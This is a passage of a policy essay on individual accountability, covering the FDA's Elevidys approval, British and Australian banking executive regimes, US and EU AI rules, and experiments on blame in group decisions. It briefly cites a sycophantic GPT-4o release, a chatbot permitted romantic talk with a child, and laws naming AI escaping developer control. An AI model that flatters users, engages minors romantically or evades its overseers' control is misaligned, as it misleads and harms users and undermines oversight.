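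Marks excluded older boys partly to protect them. The virus triggers antibodies that may prevent a patient from receiving another gene therapy later, so a boy given an ineffective treatment could lose his chance of a better one. Pink Sheet's *Elevidys’ Age-Restricted Indication Not Negotiable, CBER’s Peter Marks Told Sarepta* reports that Marks himself told the company the age limit was not negotiable.

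### The second approval, in 2024

The trial meant to confirm the benefit involved 125 boys aged four to seven. After a year, both groups had improved on the North Star scale, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. Boys who received Elevidys did better on several timed tests.

| Measure | Average advantage of Elevidys over placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
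| North Star score (main measure) | 0.65 points | −0.45 to 1.74 |
| Rising from the floor | 0.64 seconds | 0.23 to 1.06 |
| Walking or running 10 metres | 0.42 seconds | 0.13 to 0.71 |
| Climbing four steps | 0.36 seconds | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Walking or running 100 metres | 3.29 seconds | −1.70 to 8.28 |

Sarepta asked the FDA to approve Elevidys for Duchenne patients of any age, including those who could no longer walk. Singer and Wang recommended refusal. Researchers who test many measures often find a favourable result by chance, so they normally choose a main measure in advance and set rules for testing the rest. Sarepta had not set rules for the other measures, and Singer and Wang left the usual significance tests for those measures out of their review because they considered them too misleading. They added that the improvements were small and of unclear value to patients.

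The reviewers did not dismiss the families' accounts. They agreed that a lasting improvement was unlikely to be a placebo effect, and they thought Elevidys might help some patients, though nobody yet knew how to identify them.

Marks overruled the reviewers in a second *Center Director Decisional Memo* in June 2024. He acknowledged that the trial had failed on its main measure, but thought the other results, taken together, showed a benefit. The FDA had accepted two of the timed tests, rising from the floor and climbing steps, as the main measures for other Duchenne drugs. Among 17 boys whose micro-dystrophin Sarepta had measured, higher levels were associated with faster times on two of the tests. Marks argued that even a partial improvement could affect whether a child remains able to climb stairs.

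The reviewers had the stronger statistical argument. The earlier drugs had to succeed on a test their makers had chosen beforehand, whereas Marks relied on the timed tests after the main measure had failed. But three of the four timed tests favoured Elevidys, and on two of them six- and seven-year-olds gained at least as much as younger boys. That gave him some basis for dropping the age limit he had set a year earlier.

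Marks gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. He had much less evidence for the second decision, since Sarepta had data on only eight patients who could not walk, from a study with no placebo group. He reasoned that because Elevidys worked in the same way in all patients, the micro-dystrophin it produced was reasonably likely to help these patients too.

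### The deaths and the later restrictions

In 2025 Sarepta announced that two patients had died after receiving Elevidys, the first in March and the second in June. Both were boys who could no longer walk, and both died of acute liver failure. A third patient, a 51-year-old man, died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*. That therapy used the same type of virus.

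In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company at first refused, then agreed. On 28 July the agency recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk. It had concluded with the Brazilian authorities that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment, as described in AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). The FDA's statement gave readers less explanation than Marks had a year before. It did not address the three earlier deaths, which Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* found hard to explain scientifically.

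In November 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Elevidys for patients who could not walk. It also added its most prominent type of warning, about fatal liver failure, and required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year. It kept the approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, which left that part of Marks's 2024 decision in place. In July, Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that sales of the drug were falling and that Sarepta had lost most of its market value in two years.

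The reviewers had objected because Elevidys might not work, not because it might kill, so the deaths only partly proved them right. They knew that it often affected the liver, but considered the safety data acceptable for such a serious disease, and Marks agreed. However, they concluded that the known risks were not worth taking without a proven benefit. Had Marks followed their advice, boys who could not walk could have received Elevidys only in trials. He had noted that safety data on these patients were limited, so he would have to explain why he considered them sufficient.

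### What outsiders could check

The public could learn who had made these decisions without a leak or a lawsuit. BioPharma Dive reported the 2023 disagreement the day after the approval. Public Citizen, a consumer group, later quoted a passage it found disturbing from the 2024 review, in which Singer and Wang recorded that Marks was "overriding the review team's recommendation".

Readers can also compare Marks's reasons with the objections and with his own earlier views. In 2023 he worried that antibodies would keep older boys from receiving a better gene therapy. Singer and Wang warned of the same danger in 2024, but Marks did not mention antibodies in his second memo. He wrote only that the FDA had not yet approved any better gene therapy.

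Marks's figures can also be checked. He argued that the improvement in rising from the floor mattered to patients because it was 0.4 rises per second, far above a published threshold of 0.023. But he gave a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07, which does not contain 0.4. The correct figure is presumably 0.04. That is still above the threshold, but by much less, and the lower end of the interval is below the threshold.

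The memos also help readers correct an error by the FDA. In July 2025, the agency's announcement gave June 2023 as the date of the approval for patients who could not walk, but Marks granted it a year later.

However, Singer and Wang noted that the review team had not reviewed Marks's 2024 memo. The team had answered Sarepta's arguments, many of which Marks adopted, and he had discussed the evidence with them, but they had no chance to reply in writing to his final reasoning. Given that chance, they might have caught the misplaced decimal point.

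At OpenAI, a comparable record would have shown who decided to release the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and how that person responded to the testers who were uneasy about it. At Meta, the record would contain a signed explanation of why a chatbot could have a romantic conversation with a child, alongside any objection from the safety staff, and a manager might well hesitate to sign it.

AI companies could not copy all of the FDA's process, however. The FDA judges products made by others, while a developer's decision-maker works for the company that hopes to profit. Marks also had to show that the evidence met a legal standard, "substantial evidence of effectiveness", so readers knew what he was trying to prove. An AI company would have to state its own standard before anyone could judge whether a rule met it.

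### No penalty for the decision

Marks left the FDA in the spring of 2025, shortly after Sarepta announced the first death, but the reported reasons for his departure concern vaccines. *Top US vaccine official resigns citing RFK ‘misinformation’ push* (Cohrs Zhang, 2025) reports that he resigned over what he called efforts by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to spread misinformation. CIDRAP's *Ouster of top FDA vaccine official prompts concern from lawmakers, scientists* cites a Washington Post report that Kennedy's department had told him to resign or be fired. Marks later told the Associated Press that he had tried to stop Kennedy from getting unrestricted access to a vaccine safety database, according to Fierce Pharma's *Former CBER head Peter Marks says he blocked RFK Jr*.

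No one seems to have imposed any other consequence on Marks for approving Elevidys. He explained his decision unusually well, but he was not fully accountable by Bovens's definition, because no forum appears to have questioned him and passed judgement on it. He may not have deserved a penalty. An official can make a defensible choice under uncertainty that turns out badly, and if every such choice ended a career, officials would refuse too many treatments. But somebody with the power to question him could have asked about the antibodies and the eight patients.

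Marks has since left the FDA, and by November 2026 the agency also had a new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas (FDA, 2026). Officials who inherit the Elevidys file can still read in the memos why Marks approved the drug and who disagreed.

### One person's errors and outside pressure

When one person makes the decision, a single misjudgement can outweigh the work of a whole team. In 2024, Marks also decided whether the new trial had confirmed his own prediction from 2023. Among four- and five-year-olds, the advantage on the North Star scale was 2.4 points in the first trial and 1.3 in the second, where it could have been due to chance. Someone who had not made the first decision might have found it easier to call that result a failure.

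Requiring the reviewers' consent would have prevented this approval, but refusal could also have been a mistake. If Elevidys does slow the disease, some boys would have lost muscle that they could never regain. The reviewers and Marks disagreed partly about statistics and partly about which mistake would be worse. The second question is a value judgement that statistical training does not settle. There is a good case for giving such a judgement to someone the public can identify.

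But people who want a particular answer can also identify that person. In December 2023, while the FDA was examining the new trial, patient advocates wrote to Marks by name. In Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *ELEVIDYS Review Community Letter* (2023), they stressed how hard it is to measure the effects of Duchenne. Parents of dying children have every right to make that argument, and it may be correct. The argument also suited Sarepta, whose trial had failed on its main measure.

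A committee with no public names could also give in to such pressure, because company executives would know whom to contact even if parents did not. With a named official, outsiders can at least compare the decision with the specialists' advice and ask what changed his mind. Marks could not have given in to families or to Sarepta and then claimed that his reviewers had recommended the decision, because their objections were public.

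Written dissent protects against pressure only if reviewers feel free to write it, and it does not reveal private conversations. Marks wrote that he had discussed the 2024 application with senior colleagues, but he did not name them or describe their advice. Nothing in the published memos suggests that he gave way to improper pressure, though he could have done so without the memos showing it.

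## Named executives in banks and what AI law requires

Critics of the Elevidys approval know to question Peter Marks, because the FDA had given one official the power to decide. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it was rarely so clear who was responsible at a British bank. Boards and committees had approved the lending that ruined several banks, and regulators struggled to hold any one executive to account. Parliament later required banks to name in advance the executive in charge of each important activity. The main AI laws in the United States have no similar requirement, and the EU's nearest equivalent is a voluntary code.

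### Why so few bankers answered for the crisis

HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, needed a rescue in 2008 after years of reckless lending. The regulator fined one former executive, Peter Cummings, £500,000 and banned him from the industry for life. Cummings had run the corporate lending division, so pursuing him was reasonable. But the board had backed the bank's rapid growth, and the regulator never penalised the chairman or the chief executives of that period.

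In 2012, after bankers were found to have rigged the benchmark interest rate LIBOR, the UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Its final report was *Changing banking for good* (2013). The commission complained that senior figures had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall" (UK Parliament, *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*). According to the FCA (2013), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, the commission heard individuals excuse themselves by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

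An executive who attended the meeting can say that everyone decided, and one who missed it can say that he did not know, and Valukas heard both excuses when he investigated GM.

The commission wanted banks to assign responsibilities to particular people before anything went wrong. The Bank of England agreed, in *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, that these people should be aware of their responsibilities and "have formally accepted them". The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes it as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

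### Statements, maps and reasonable steps

The FCA runs the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks are financially sound. Nobody can take a senior manager's job at a bank without the regulators' approval. Each candidate needs a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will be in charge of. The bank must also keep a responsibilities map showing who is responsible for what, and who reports to whom, across the whole firm. Two executives may share a responsibility, for instance in a job share, but regulators expect each of them to answer for all of it.

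The paperwork is meant to expose gaps in responsibility. If no executive's statement covers lending through the bank's app, the bank should notice before the app starts lending to people who cannot repay. A ferry company that had to map its managers' responsibilities in this way would have found it harder to leave no one responsible for safety.

A senior manager is not automatically guilty when something goes wrong in her area. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended, a regulator that wants to penalise her for the bank's breach has to prove all of the following:

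- She was a senior manager when the bank broke one of its regulatory duties.
- She was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
- She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The bank's documents should settle what a senior manager's job covered, so most disputes will be about the steps she took. Regulators consider what she knew, what she ought to have known, and whether she gave the work to someone suitable and then supervised it. This test resembles Thompson's view of negligent ignorance and the German court's demand that each director in the leather spray case do what was possible and reasonable. But a senior manager has the advantage of knowing beforehand which problems she is responsible for.

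The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how the test works. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many were locked out of their accounts. The board had approved the move, and a sister company had built the system with the help of many subcontractors. Five years later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to check the sister company's assurance that the company was ready. The regulators also fined TSB £48.65 million.

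Abarca was in charge of this part of the work and had accepted an important answer without testing it, though he had not made the decision alone and other people's mistakes contributed to the failure. GM's investigators also failed to test an important answer when DeGiorgio told them that the ignition switch had not changed. At GM, though, it would have been much harder to say whose job it was to check.

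A senior manager is not quite the same as a named decision-maker, because a committee at the bank may still choose the lending rules. If the executive responsible for lending voted against them, she would have to explain what else she did, such as warning the board or limiting the number of loans. Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability* reports that the PRA considers the two kinds of accountability complementary if firms approach them correctly, but was not sure that they always are. It planned to seek more views on whether board and individual responsibilities reinforce each other.

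The regime also gives outsiders less information than the FDA's memos do. A public register lists senior managers and their roles, but the statements and maps go to the regulators. A customer who loses their savings can find out who runs the bank's lending, but probably not what that person knew or why a committee overruled them.

### The burden of proof

The commission had proposed a tougher rule, under which an executive would have to prove that she had taken reasonable steps once a regulator had shown a breach in her area. Parliament put this reversal of the burden of proof into the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, along with a new crime of taking a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail.

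Lawyers immediately objected to changing the burden of proof. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) argued that banks usually take key decisions collectively, and that the change "smacks of changing the rules to win the game". An executive who had behaved well but kept few notes might be unable to prove it. But she normally has far better access to the evidence than a regulator does, and she should not benefit from a committee's confusion if she was paid to manage it.

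The Treasury abandoned the reversed burden of proof in October 2015, before it took effect. It had decided to extend the regime to all authorised financial firms, and officially argued that the reversed burden would be disproportionate for so many smaller businesses. Banks had also objected strongly, so critics saw the decision as a concession to them. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, said the change was one of process, not substance, since senior managers still had to take reasonable steps.

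Bailey was right about what executives must do, but the burden of proof matters a lot when records are missing. If the reversed burden had applied at GM, the executive in charge of investigations would have had to show that she supervised them properly, and without notes she would probably have failed. Under the rule Parliament finally adopted, the regulator would have had to show that she didn't. It could argue that keeping no records was unreasonable, but that argument would be weaker in a case where the notes were merely brief than in one like GM's, where it would be strong.

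### Evidence from Britain

The PRA published its own assessment, the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), nearly five years into the regime. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the assessment concluded that senior people were taking more responsibility for their actions and that both firms and the PRA found it easier to hold them to account. It acknowledged that setting up the regime had been costly for firms and regulators.

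The most quoted figure comes from a survey in which about 95% of firms said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the PRA surveyed only 120 of the roughly 1,500 firms it regulates. A larger sample would not have solved the main problem, which is that the firms were telling their regulator whether its rules worked. They had also spent money on compliance and may have wanted to believe it was worthwhile. The survey is better evidence that banks accepted the regime than that their executives now notice problems sooner.

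Fines on senior managers have been rare. The first went to Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who paid about £640,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Because the misconduct was his own, the regulators did not need a responsibilities map to attribute it to him. Abarca's case is a better test of the regime because it concerned work that many people shared.

The small number of cases might mean that executives have become more careful, or that regulators still find carelessness hard to prove. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) notes that the PRA sees the regime mainly as a supervisory tool and admits that cases take a long time. Supervisors can use a statement of responsibilities without fining anyone. For example, they can call the executive in charge of a risky loan book, ask what she is doing about it and call again in a month. This makes executives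 answerable in practice but leaves almost no public evidence for researchers to count.

In July 2025, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) proposed reducing the regime's burden without undermining high standards. In April 2026, the regulators issued final rules for a first phase of the reforms. FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes to criminal record checks, references, the rules on statements and maps, and the 12-week rule, which lets a firm cover for an absent senior manager. Most changes took effect on 24 April, and improvements to reporting followed on 10 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026).

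CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026) explains that a second phase requires Parliament to amend the 2000 Act. HM Treasury's response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), also includes a shorter deadline for regulators to decide on new senior managers. The first phase keeps the statements, the maps and the duty to take reasonable steps, so it will help show whether executives remain as careful with fewer forms. If they do, much of the paperwork was unnecessary, but it is too early to tell.

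### Evidence from Australia

Australia introduced a similar scheme, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, for its largest banks in 2018 and for others a year later. Banks had to register "accountable persons" and state what each was responsible for. One purpose, according to Sheedy's slides on the scheme, was to stop executives "hiding behind ignorance and group decision making processes". The Financial Accountability Regime has since replaced the scheme and also covers insurers and pension funds.

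Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, studied the regime's effects with a survey and 41 interviews across 15 organisations. They found that senior executives felt more accountable under the regime and became more diligent about risk. The researchers describe this as more "system 2" behaviour, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking.

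Sheedy adds in *Before the horse has bolted*, a summary for company directors, that executives were more careful and took more interest in risk management in the areas where they were individually accountable. Their subordinates then copied them. On a committee, an executive who starts asking who tested a product may therefore change what junior staff bring to the next meeting. Sheedy had earlier reported that registered persons felt the most accountable, and that feeling more accountable was not associated with excessive stress at work.

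This is better evidence of changed behaviour than the British survey, because the researchers were independent of the regulator and asked people in confidence what had changed. According to the slides, the interviewees worked in risk, compliance and assurance, so they were well placed to notice whether executives had begun to ask harder questions. But their departments also gain influence when executives take risk seriously, and the study did not measure whether banks harmed fewer customers.

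It is also hard to say which part of the regime made the difference, because Australia combined individual responsibilities with rules that delayed executives' bonuses and let banks cancel them after poor results. A major public inquiry was also exposing misconduct at the same banks in 2018 and 2019, which would have made many executives more careful anyway. The study supports the view that naming people changes how they work, at least when money and reputation are also at stake, but it does not show that naming someone on an organisation chart would have the same effect on its own.

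An AI company could make a named executive responsible for its rules on self-harm, write two pages about her duties and change nothing else. At another company, the executive could ask the engineers how the model behaves after three hours of conversation, and refuse to approve the rules until they had an answer. Both companies would have the same responsibilities map, so the map would not show whether naming an executive had changed anything beyond the paperwork.

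### What AI companies must do

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, before any of the laws discussed here took effect, developers including OpenAI, Meta and xAI promised to develop internal accountability frameworks and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The commitments were about severe risks, and the companies did not promise to publish who held these roles. More than a year later, Meta could answer questions about its leaked standards without naming anyone.

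Four newer sets of rules go further in some respects.

| Rules | Is a person responsible by name? | Everyday behaviour rules | Who can demand an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Barely covered; the main duties concern catastrophic risk | State Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; same framework duty as California | Barely covered, for the same reason | State Attorney General and a new oversight office |
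| EU code of practice | Companies assign roles to executives, but need not publish names | Companies must describe them to regulators | European Commission's AI Office |
| White House accord | No | Focus on severe risks and unauthorised access | A committee of each company's board |

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), enacted in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out, but the law does not require a specific person to be in charge. Developers must also give the public a way to contact them, which could be a web form.

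A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things the law lists, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A rule that lets a chatbot help with nerve agents could therefore fall under the law. The diet rule, Meta's romantic passages and OpenAI's instruction to keep talking would not, even if they harmed thousands of teenagers in separate conversations.

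Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The developer pays it, and it cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A developer also breaks the law if it breaks its own framework. If it chose to require in that framework that its head of safety approve every model release, the Attorney General could seek a penalty from it for releasing a model without her approval.

Two other parts of SB 53 would be useful if they covered behaviour rules. When a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this duty had covered the Model Spec, OpenAI would have had to explain why it changed "should not" to "should never" in its instructions on mental health. Large developers must also let staff who work on critical safety risks report dangers anonymously. They must share these reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors,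 except those accused in them. An executive who received such a report could hardly claim not to have known about the danger.

California also shifts the burden of proof to the developer once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This protects employees who object, while the abandoned British rule would have put pressure on whoever was in charge.

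*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check them. This may be sensible when companies know much more than regulators, but it leaves companies free to divide up responsibility as they like. The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's framework duties and definition of catastrophic risk as identical to California's. A New York developer can therefore also satisfy the framework duty without naming an executive.

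New York adds a more specialised regulator. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that an office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and that both the office and the Attorney General can enforce parts of it. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a duty to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

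The department that will house the new office already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff will be used to asking which executive is in charge of a problem. The rules the office writes will partly determine whether they can require AI companies to identify that executive.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models comes closest to the British regime. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to define who is responsible, at every level of the organisation, for managing systemic risks, which are those serious enough to affect the EU's public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

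The code describes one arrangement that counts as compliance, though companies may organise themselves differently. A committee of the board oversees the risks. Executives such as the head of research or product are responsible for the risks their own work creates, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the system works. A company organised this way would have a particular executive to question about each risk.

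Separating these jobs would have helped in several of the earlier cases. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release the sycophantic update, an executive with no stake in the launch could have asked what the uneasy testers meant. But a head of product responsible for a risk may not be the person who approved a particular sentence in the rules.

The code also covers everyday behaviour rules more directly than American law does. In a report on each model, the company must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, which principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The company must also supply the system prompt. The AI Office can therefore read the rules, or at least a description of them, even if the company hasn't published them.

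Someone can read a rule without having a duty to assess it. Companies must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and a rule that encouraged millions of teenagers to depend on a chatbot might well create one. A bad rule on diet plans would probably be too narrow to count.

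Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, including by fining them. It can request documents and other information to check whether a company complies. It could plausibly use that power to learn which executive was responsible for a systemic risk. It would have a weaker case for demanding the name of everyone who approved a rule on romantic role play, unless it could connect the rule to such a risk. The public has no comparable right to ask. The code also doesn't protect users of every chatbot, since Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, a few weeks before its standards leaked.

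### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, whose draft code was then open for comment, is not on the list.

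The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a text that sets out four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, paying particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them.

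The companies gave no dates in September, but agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls. The companies only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

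It will be easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but the audit may do little about a harmful behaviour rule. The auditors will assess whether controls are "operating as intended". If Meta had intended its chatbots to follow the leaked standards, an auditor could have found that they complied fully. Someone also has to judge whether the standards themselves are acceptable, and the accord does not clearly assign that job for everyday conversations.

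The signatures identify one person at each company, including Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, so journalists will know whom to ask if a company misses a deadline. This is a form of Bovens's hierarchical accountability, but a signature on a promise to build controls is much less specific than a bank executive's statement of responsibilities.

The accord's signatories call it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards a common standard but notes that other questions about governing advanced AI remain open. For now, a company's board committee is best placed to ask which executive is behind each set of behaviour rules and what objections staff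 raised, but the published commitments do not oblige it to ask or to publish what it learns.

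## Experiments on decisions taken in groups

Regulators who require companies to name a responsible executive assume that people take more care when a decision is clearly theirs. Critics of committees assume that outsiders find it harder to blame a group than to blame one person. Economists and psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly on students who could earn a little money at someone else's expense.

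### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, €10 each if they agreed to the killing of healthy young mice. Beforehand, they watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Of the 124 who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if anyone in a group took their €10, eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all the mice died.

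The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, so the experiment saved some of them. The participants learned this only afterwards.

Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation. Let the €10 be worth 1 to a participant, and let c be how much the deaths of the mice would trouble her. Let p be the probability that the other seven all refuse, which is the only case in which her choice decides whether the mice die. If she takes the money, her payoff is 1 − c. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − p, so her expected payoff is −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is at least as good for her whenever pc ≤ 1.

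Someone deciding alone knows that her choice determines the outcome, so she takes the €10 only if the death troubles her no more than the money pleases her. Someone in a group who sees a one-in-four chance that the others will all refuse takes the money even if the deaths trouble her four times as much as it pleases her. Participants' estimates of the chance that their choice would decide the outcome fit this account, since those who thought it was low took the money much more often. But about 18% of those who were certain that their choice made no difference still refused.

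From these answers, Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9% of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if deciding alone. If so, most members of each group would have rejected the outcome they jointly produced. The estimate assumes that people's own scruples do not influence their guesses about others, but someone who wants the money has a motive to think the others greedy. In a later experiment, 87 onlookers with no such motive made similar guesses on average, which makes self-deception less likely.

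That later experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When participants were in groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everyone in the group gave up their €10, and nothing otherwise.

| What was at stake | How people decided | Participants | Took the €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Alone | 124 | 46.0% |
| Mice | Eight at once | 128 | 58.6% |
| Donation | Alone | 121 | 39.7% |
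| Donation | Eight at once | 120 | 58.3% |
| Donation | Eight in turn | 240 | 72.1% |

People who chose in turn could see the earlier choices, and once somebody had destroyed the donation, almost everyone else took the money. When the game was played a second time, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups that chose simultaneously but hardly changed among people deciding alone. Among those who chose first in a sequence, the share rose from 43% to 77%, presumably because most had seen the donation destroyed in the first round.

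A company would recreate this arrangement if a product team could take a draft rule to any of eight managers and needed only one to approve it. Each manager could say that one of the others would have signed. If every reviewer must sign off, one refusal stops the rule, so no reviewer has this excuse. But a reviewer can still tell herself that somebody else will refuse if the rule is really dangerous.

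### Two people who could each prevent the harm

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, tested something closer to a sign-off procedure. They used a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money another receives. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a later discussion of the experiment, reports that 74% of players in the basic version chose to give up $1 so that the receiver gained $4. In another version, two players decided together, and the selfish outcome required both to choose it, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2006).

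Either player could therefore guarantee the fair outcome, yet Dana, Weber and Kuang found significantly less generous behaviour. The calculation about mice cannot explain this, because a player's choice affected the outcome only if her partner chose selfishly, and then she faced the same options as someone deciding alone. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Sharing the decision seems to make a selfish choice look less unfair.

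Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017) write in *Partners in Crime* that a growing body of evidence shows people behaving more selfishly together than alone. They use the term "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that acting badly troubles people less when more people are involved in the decision. This is a warning for companies that rely on vetoes. Under a sign-off procedure, each department's signature carries full responsibility in principle, but the people signing may not feel it.

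Even so, adding people can leave the person at risk better off. In *Revisiting the Bystander Effect*, Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2017) ran dictator games in which other people could also help the recipient. Each person gave less when others were present, but the recipient ended up with more. Similarly, five reviewers who each read a little less carefully may still catch more of the dangerous rules than one careful reviewer would, if they do not all skip the same pages.

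The partner in a joint decision may also be a machine, for instance if a company has a language model check its draft rules. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, compared pairs of people with pairs made up of a person and a computer. They found no difference in how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant difference in people's choices.

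### Handing over the decision and the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured whom other people blamed for a decision, whereas the experiments above measured what deciders did. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, with 5 for everyone, or unequally, with 9 each for himself and the second player and 1 each for the two recipients. He could also pass the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. A recipient could then spend one point to take up to seven from the others. Each point was worth three Swiss francs, then about $2.40.

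The main version had 144 participants. The table shows the average number of points recipients deducted after an unequal split. The last row comes from a separate version with 132 participants, in which the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die.

| Who chose the unequal split | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
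| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The first player avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment by delegating, although he could have guaranteed an equal split himself. Players understood this, and 56% delegated when recipients could punish them, compared with only 17% when nobody could. In a ten-round version, recipients did not learn to punish delegators more, and players delegated more often as they gained experience.

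Delegation shifted the blame but did not make outcomes noticeably worse. When recipients could punish, 39% of groups ended up with the unequal split if delegation was possible, compared with 38% if it was not. This is partly because most of the players to whom the decision was delegated chose the equal split.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose predicting blame from how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose recipients expect a 20% chance of an unequal split at the start and a 40% chance once the first player passes the decision to the second. If the second player then chooses the unequal split, she has raised the probability by 60 points and the first player has raised it by 20, so she bears three-quarters of the responsibility and he bears the rest. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.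 By the same reasoning, a board that sends a rule to a team known to approve everything would keep most of the responsibility, because the outcome was almost certain before the team met.

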